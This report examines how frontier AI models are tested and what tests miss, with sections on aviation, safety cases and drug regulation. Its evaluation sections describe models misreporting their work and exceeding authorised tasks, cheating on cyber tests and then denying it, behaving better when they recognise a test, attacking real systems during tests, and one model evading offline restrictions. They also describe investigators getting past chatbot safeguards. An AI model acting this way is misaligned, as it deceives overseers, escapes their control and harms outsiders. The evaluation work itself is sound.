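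Low probabilities also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, at least one would almost certainly produce it.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared these with the results for larger ones. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% did. However, the average error was about a factor of 50, which implies that some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

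Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, where most of them worked. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of attempts. They also forecast how often a model would pick power-seeking or self-protective options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instruction in the test sample had made the bad option the more likely one.

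This is useful progress because it warns developers of failures that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But the researchers extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion a day requires extrapolating a millionfold. They expect the line to continue, but they could not check this without generating millions or billions of requests. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so the forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it. The method may work better after release. A developer could apply it to real traffic and get a warning when the riskiest requests come close to succeeding.

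### Claims that need fewer tests

A developer can also claim that a model lacks a capability, which is easier to support than the claim that it never misbehaves. The developer only has to show that the model fails when it has every reasonable chance to succeed, instead of ruling out rare failures across every possible request. If a model could complete a certain attack one time in ten, 30 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Thirty failures therefore support the claim that its success rate is below 10%, and a criminal might not find such a model worth using.

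This only works if the testers get the model's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the other systems it works with. Thirty failures with poor instructions are little evidence that the model would fail for an attacker who writes better ones. It also becomes harder to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability as models improve. After the UK institute's test, for example, nobody could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to break into a defended network. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

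A developer can also limit what the model can reach. If an AI assistant has no access to a company's bank account, it cannot empty the account, however strangely it behaves. The developer then has to show that the barrier works, and a barrier can be much simpler than a model. For instance, a few lines of ordinary code can reject any payment above $100, and an engineer can check every line.

Safety engineers have used this approach for decades. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that never let designers claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add other protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, likewise argue that designers should make a life-critical system easy to analyse from the start,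 with few interacting parts.

Barriers can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer reaches a user once in 100 million requests, and the developer could support each figure with about 30,000 clean trials instead of running 300 million on the combined system. But independence is again doubtful. A request written in code might confuse both the model and the filter, and attackers will look for requests that do. Barriers around frontier models have also failed, as when test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside platforms. Limiting access also makes an assistant less useful if it can no longer send money or use the internet.

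### How aviation certifies what it cannot test

Airliners carry complex software that nobody could test to the required level of reliability. The usual target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A manufacturer that flew a new aircraft for 3,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would have shown only that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours, which is a million times the target rate.

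Regulators therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. Design rules require engineers to work out what could go wrong and to take more precautions where the consequences would be worse. Critical systems have spare sensors, computers and power supplies, which are meant to keep any single fault from bringing down an aircraft. Process evidence shows that programmers specified, reviewed and tested their code in approved ways. Service history comes from millions of hours in the air, and manufacturers try to keep it relevant by changing proven designs only a little at a time.

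Littlewood and Strigini criticise how this system handles software. They quote an aviation standard which states that no available method can estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so it gives guidance on good practice instead of setting a numerical requirement. They argue that good practice is weaker evidence than it seems. If an assessor knows only that a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the probability that the next will succeed is only 11/12. In their later article they complain that the industry still collects little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

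Airliners with computerised controls have flown for decades, and serious accidents are very rare. This record is good evidence that they are safe, but it accumulated only after the aircraft entered service, and it is less informative about new parts.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known example. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software, MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In each crash, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

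Each kind of evidence for the safety of the Boeing 737 MAX had a gap. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one at a time. Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so the design rules did not require more redundancy. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail without fully revising the safety analysis. The 737's long service history provided little evidence about MCAS because earlier models did not have it.

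The software did what its designers had specified, so testing the code against its specification would not have revealed the danger. The mistake was in the assumptions about how the sensor, software and pilots would behave together. A realistic test, in which ordinary crews faced a false sensor reading without warning, might have exposed it in less than a billion hours.

Frontier AI developers can borrow some of aviation's methods, but they have much less knowledge to draw on than aircraft designers, who have decades of experience with similar machines and understand the physics well. Aircraft makers and regulators can also correct mistakes more easily than a developer that has published a model's weights. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and before it carried passengers again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors.

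### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides an overall claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the overall claim must be explicit because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

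A developer might claim that hosted access to a frontier model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that safeguards block most requests for the rest, and that staff will notice and ban people who keep trying. Capability tests would support the first point, attacks on the safeguards by hired experts the second, and trials of the monitoring system the third. Publishing the weights would undermine the second and third points, so the developer would need a new case for the same model.

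A safety case can combine kinds of evidence that would each be too weak alone, and it gives critics specific claims to challenge. A reviewer of the 737 MAX who saw the claim that pilots would react within seconds could have asked for the experiment supporting it. The developer can also specify in the case what would invalidate it. If the developer promises that staff will catch persistent attackers within a day, and one goes unnoticed for a month, the case has failed and the developer should restrict access until it has a better one.

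Setting out an argument does not supply missing evidence. If a case needs ten claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 60% chance of being sound. The people who write the case may also overlook a danger, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to be satisfied too soon.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) observes that safety claims can rarely be certain, so expert judgement will continue to play a part. Even a small doubt about a claim can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the remaining 1% of cases the system might not work at all, so the chance that it fails when needed could be slightly above 1%, about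 a hundred times the claimed rate. Developers understand frontier models much less well than engineers understand shutdown systems, so the doubt about a model's safety argument will often be larger than any failure rate its developers can measure.

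## What have tests of frontier AI models caught and missed?

Developers and governments have now tested enough frontier models for others to judge how well the tests work. The UK's AISI alone studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Tests have been good at revealing what models can do, but much worse at showing how models will behave outside the test or how much they would help someone do harm.

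### How evaluators test a model

A system card such as OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 covers both the model's abilities and the safeguards around it, which evaluators study in different ways. In computer security, the simplest capability evaluation is a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack, with many steps that depend on one another.

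Evaluators often start by asking models written questions about biology and chemistry. AISI gave its questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Frontier models now score far higher than the experts in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry. Answering questions is only part of laboratory work, so AISI also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

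Evaluators test safeguards by trying to make the model answer requests it should refuse. In behavioural tests, they give it tasks and check whether it follows instructions, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on what it did. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. One group attempts a task with the model and another without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Uplift studies come closest to measuring risk, but they are the slowest method because people have to do the tasks.

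Test results depend on the evaluators' access. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is a better way to find out what it can do, while testing the public version shows what a customer could get from it. Outside evaluators also benefit from experience with earlier models. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could compare it with models given the same tests since 2023.

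In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate its latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023.

### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* puts its score on easier, "apprentice"-level tasks above 85% and describes several other models as broadly comparable.

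The difference was clearer on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. On average it got through 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who used only the easier tasks might have concluded that very little had changed.

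AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the test range had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. But by May, AISI had tested a later saved version of the same model, called a checkpoint, which solved Cooling Tower. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) concludes from this that organisations may be wrong to reassess the threat only when a developer announces a new model.

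| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

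The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts support a success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, on that range under those conditions.

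Zero Energy is the hardened network that AISI described in December. The institute built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, helped review the design. According to Help Net Security, the network has separate systems for offices, network management and research. The models had a connection to the network but no passwords, and their only objective was to take over the research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools.

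Besides the misconfigured router and the absence of a security team, the models benefited from software that lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

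These tests caught a large and rapid increase in capability. They are most convincing when a model succeeds, because if GPT-6.2 Astra takes over the network, it has shown that it can. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, since it might have done better with other tools or a larger budget. It is also hard to tell how far the Astra models have overtaken Mythos Preview, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results only for OpenAI's models. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models later.

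### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI also rates its own models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework has two thresholds for cyber security, the higher of which is Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September 2026.

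AISI's December result supports the rating. Zero Energy resembles the second condition quite closely, although the target was a simulation without human defenders.

OpenAI may still release a model that it rates Critical. The framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and it requires safeguards during development even if no release is planned. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited group in September. By 27 October it had released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, with the protections it had built for Astra. Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per token (a chunk of text that a model reads or writes), and OpenAI gives copying details from invoices into accounting software as an example of its use.

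Eight weeks after OpenAI first gave a model its highest cyber rating, people could use a model with the same rating for office work. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, because customers get a cheap and useful product and few of them can use it to attack anyone. But the capability tests that led to the rating cannot show whether the safeguards work, and misjudging the safeguards would now affect many more people.

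### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Behavioural tests led OpenAI in September to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision.

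Jain described the problem as a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less prone to "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task became difficult. A persistent model is more useful, but it is also more likely to get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. If a user asks it to tidy a shared folder and some files are locked, the user probably wants it to stop and ask.

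Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after what Bloomberg describes as an effort to establish stronger safeguards.

This is good evidence that a pre-deployment test can change a company's decision. It is weaker evidence that the decision was right, because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A model that served customers well but endangered everybody else would test the company's caution more.

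### A release that OpenAI withdrew

In an older case, tests missed a fault that users noticed within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained afterwards that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery, so the company had no figure to weigh against the good results. It went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

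The trial with users may even have made matters worse, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI could easily have measured flattery, and afterwards said that it would. It made its mistake in choosing what to measure, which larger samples do not fix. OpenAI was able to withdraw the model quickly because it hosted the model itself.

### The evaluation gap

Current AI capabilities are what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged", which is one likely reason for the evaluation gap between tests and real use. A leading system may solve a very hard mathematical problem but fail to count the objects in a picture. A high average score can therefore hide a weakness that matters greatly to a particular user.

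Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's ranges was still improving when it reached its budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further improvement with a larger one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards its December results as a minimum too. Although a company deciding whether to rely on a model for its accounts should probably discount the test scores somewhat, a government worried about attackers should assume that they will get more out of the model than the testers did.

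Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI checked broke the rules of its cyber tasks, and most denied it afterwards. If a model finds the answer to a challenge in a file that the testers forgot to remove, counting this as a success may overstate its skill at breaking into systems, while counting it as a failure may understate how resourceful it is. The denials also mean that evaluators cannot rely on the model's own account of how it got its result.

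Sometimes evaluators cannot settle on a single figure. METR, an American organisation that measures how well models work on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. A rule requiring extra safeguards above a certain time horizon would be difficult to apply to such a model.

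### The GAO's covert tests

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested four released chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* notes that the developers did not know about the tests. According to MeriTalk, investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to a scenario with an attack on the electricity grid.

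All four products refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point. GAO investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours. They checked the resulting plans with experts and judged them largely viable. The GAO's report, published on 18 November, omits the investigators' methods.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* describes mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date that matched no scheduled event. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from theirs. The GAO tested each product once, and agreed that its results therefore had no statistical significance and could not be used to rank the four.

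Anthropic raised the more basic question of whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would have. This concerns marginal risk, the risk that a deployment adds beyond what substitutes already make possible. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The tests therefore show that a determined person could get past the safeguards, but not how much that person would gain by doing so.

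In a larger study in late 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 violent scenarios on ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help, while Claude usually refused and was the only one that reliably discouraged the user. Yet the GAO's investigators later got usable information from Claude too. A chatbot can refuse most people who ask and still help someone who spends a day trying, so developers need to test for both.

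By November the GAO's findings were also out of date. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* quotes OpenAI's reply that the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra, and says the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The GAO did not verify this. Replaying old requests is a fairly easy test, because a real attacker would change the requests when they stopped working.

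The developers' own tests may have caught these weaknesses. A company may know that persistent people can get past its safeguards and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

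Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that, in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model said without being asked that it suspected it was being tested. The true rate of recognition may have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, so the model had probably looked a little better in the tests than it was.

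Developers have since replaced both models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. How much recognition affects a passing result depends on how often it occurs and in which tests. If a model completes 300 trials without misbehaving, the rule of three implies that its failure rate is probably below one in 100. But if the model recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others provide evidence.

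- If it recognises 13% of the tests at random, 261 useful trials remain, and the bound hardly changes.
- If it recognises 90%, only 30 remain, and the failure rate could be as high as one in ten.
- If it recognises every test that offers a chance to do serious harm, the clean record provides no evidence about serious harm.

The last case is the most worrying, because dramatic scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. For example, an email that happens to reveal an unguarded password to a bank's main computer looks like something a tester wrote.

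A well-behaved model might notice every test and act the same way regardless, but the test results alone would not distinguish it from a model that behaves well only when it notices a test. Evaluation awareness affects some results more than others. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Failing a capability test is weaker evidence of what the model can do, since it may not have tried. Behavioural tests are affected most, because their purpose is to find out what the model does when it thinks the situation is real.

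### Slow tests and fast models

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told *The Guardian* that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

AISI has also had to revise its forecasts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length of task models could complete would have doubled while AISI was building one range.

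Studies with people take longer still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the models might have hindered the novices or helped them substantially.

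Decision-makers most need this sort of evidence, and it is more reassuring than the models' scores on written questions. But the trial took place in mid-2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a model typically spends about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. At that pace, the leading model would have changed three or four times between the end of the laboratory work and publication. Governments therefore cannot use the trial to determine how much help a novice would get from GPT-6.2 Astra.

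Once a test exists, running it can be quick and cheap. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took less than a day and cost less than a night in many hotels, so AISI can repeat the test on every new model. Inventing harder tests and finding out what people can do with a model take longer. Evaluators can do some of the preparation before a model is ready, such as recruiting volunteers and booking laboratories, but they cannot do much to shorten the weeks a novice needs to learn to grow cells.

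### Accidents during testing

A test of a dangerous capability can itself cause harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. They were supposed to be taking part in a cyber security evaluation. Asianet Newsable reports that later investigations found unauthorised attempts to reach systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government.

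*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an accident at AISI, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to go beyond their task.

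AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. The pause overlapped with the first release of GPT-6 Astra, but AISI still completed some tests of that model. According to Mint, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

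Monitoring helps only if someone acts quickly on the alerts. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. An agent that can take over a company network in five hours could do a lot in that time.

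Evaluators therefore have to choose between realism and safety. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, which protected outsiders but denied the models something real attackers use. Assessment before deployment also carries some of the dangers it is meant to detect, because testers run the most capable models, often without safeguards, before anyone knows what they can do. The accidents did reveal behaviour on real systems that a simulation might not have shown, but they imposed on people who had never agreed to take part.

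The results up to December 2026 suggest the following division between questions that tests answer well, partly and hardly at all.

| Question | How well tests answer it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model complete this particular attack or task? | Well, if it succeeds | Success demonstrates the ability, as on Zero Energy |
| Is it more capable than the previous model? | Well, if both take the same hard test | Easy tests barely separated Mythos Preview from its rivals |
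| Does it lack a dangerous capability? | Partly | Better tools, a larger budget or more effort might change the result |
| Can a determined person get past its safeguards? | Partly | One success proves that it is possible, but failures do not rule it out |
| Does it exceed its instructions more often than its predecessor? | Partly | Tests exposed this in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model may recognise a test |
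| How much does it help a novice do harm? | Partly, and late | Trials with people take months, and developers replace models sooner |
| How will it behave when it believes that nobody is testing it? | Hardly at all | A clean record may reflect good behaviour or recognition of the test |
| How much harm will its release cause overall? | Hardly at all | The answer depends on users, attackers, defenders and substitutes |

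## What benefits are lost while a technology is withheld?

People who could have used a withheld technology either go without or use something worse. Economists have estimated this loss for medicines, a genetically modified crop and self-driving cars. Their estimates depend heavily on when the technology would otherwise have been ready and what people could use in the meantime.

### New drugs after 1962

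Some people want frontier AI models to go through an approval process like the one for medicines, whose costs researchers have long studied. Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. In 1962, Congress also required proof that the drug worked, and removed the time limit. The average number of drugs with new chemical formulas fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

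Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained or lost. He used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to project that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year under the old law, so he attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the new law. He then estimated the lost consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay for a product and what they actually pay.

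Peltzman weighed this loss against the money that people no longer wasted on useless drugs. He assumed that buyers would abandon a useless drug after some experience with it, so he compared demand one year and four years after a drug's introduction. Demand had hardly changed, which suggested there had been little waste to prevent. The net loss was between $330 million and $400 million a year, in a prescription market worth $5.2 billion. He compared it to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions.

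The main weakness of Peltzman's study is that it judges a drug's usefulness by steady demand. Steady demand shows that doctors and patients kept choosing a drug, but Congress had passed the law because it doubted that they could tell which drugs worked. Someone who takes a useless pill for a cold and recovers anyway may well buy it again. Peltzman checked his results against the judgement of hospitals and expert panels, and kept his conclusion. But when the FDA reviewed the drugs already on sale in 1962, it eventually found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that a year's new drugs caused only $0.4 million of waste in their first year, although his figure covers only new chemicals and the FDA reviewed products of all kinds. His estimate also leaves out any gain in safety.

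Starting in 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees for faster reviews. According to the economist Philipson, the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to society, while the accompanying loss of drug safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the gain exceeds the highest estimate of the harm. The FDA still required proof of safety and effectiveness, so this result supports faster assessment rather than no assessment.

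### Thalidomide

The best-known case of a delay that prevented harm comes from the same period. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also prescribed for morning sickness. A company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. About 17 were American, because the company had given samples to doctors for trials, a practice that Peltzman says was lightly regulated at the time.

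Americans lost little by waiting for thalidomide, because they could use other sedatives, and they avoided a great deal of harm. But Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up its approval, had mainly been worried about nerve damage. The evidence of birth defects came from countries where the drug was already on sale, so the delay protected Americans partly because people elsewhere were taking the risk. If every country had waited, none would have learned about the defects from patients, and the danger might have stayed hidden until somebody thought to test for it.

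Peltzman adds that the FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The case therefore supports checking safety before sale, but provides little evidence about the requirement to prove effectiveness, whose cost he was measuring.

### A different threshold for each disease

A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website points out that the right balance between approving and rejecting too readily depends on values that are hard to state or quantify. One way to make these values explicit is to ask how ill the waiting patients are. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead calculates the best limit on that chance for each of 25 deadly diseases.

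Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They measure health losses on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death).

1. The cost of approving a useless drug is the harm from its side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient.
2. The cost of rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease it would have treated, which they calculate from deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
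3. Testing has a cost too. Each extra volunteer in the trial delays a good drug a little for everyone who is waiting for it.
4. The best trial is the one whose size and threshold make the expected total cost as low as possible.

Isakov and colleagues find that the chance of approving a useless drug should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure. The trial should also be smaller, because the patients cannot wait long. For prostate cancer, the chance should be only 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is slightly too lenient. An agency that applies one standard to all products can therefore be too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others.

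These numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that half of all the drugs tested work. In that case, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the 2015 version of the threshold would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, the figure would be about 72%, and the best threshold would have to be stricter. The calculation also assumes that side effects do the same amount of harm for every disease, although some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others. And if approval became easier, companies might submit weaker drugs.

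### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012. It starts from a pessimistic estimate that the rice would save about 204,000 healthy life years, which account for both early death and disability, annually. The loss over ten years would then be about 2 million healthy life years, or 1.4 million after discounting later years at 3%.

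They also calculated that, to explain the delay, the government must have perceived the costs of approving the rice as at least $1.7 billion. They interpret this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, but it could reflect political pressure, sincere doubts about the crop, or both.

Critics mainly object that Golden Rice was not ready in 2002. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020), Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover call the claim that it was ready then "silly". As late as 2017, the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, said it still had to breed the rice into suitable Asian varieties and show that eating it improved people's vitamin A levels in ordinary communities. Drawing on surveys and interviews with more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, Stone and Glover also concluded that most commercial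 farmers would not plant it. Many families with vitamin A-deficient children had no rice land of their own. Meanwhile, the Philippines had halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency through conventional nutrition programmes.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders, and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Developers needed separate approval for each genetic modification, which made it too expensive to try several at once. They also argue that the alternatives have not ended deficiency in South Asia. Both sides may be partly right, but the estimated loss depends heavily on the date. If the rice would not have been ready until 2010, India had lost two years of benefits by 2012, or about 400,000 healthy life years before discounting instead of 2 million. Slow adoption by farmers would reduce the loss further.

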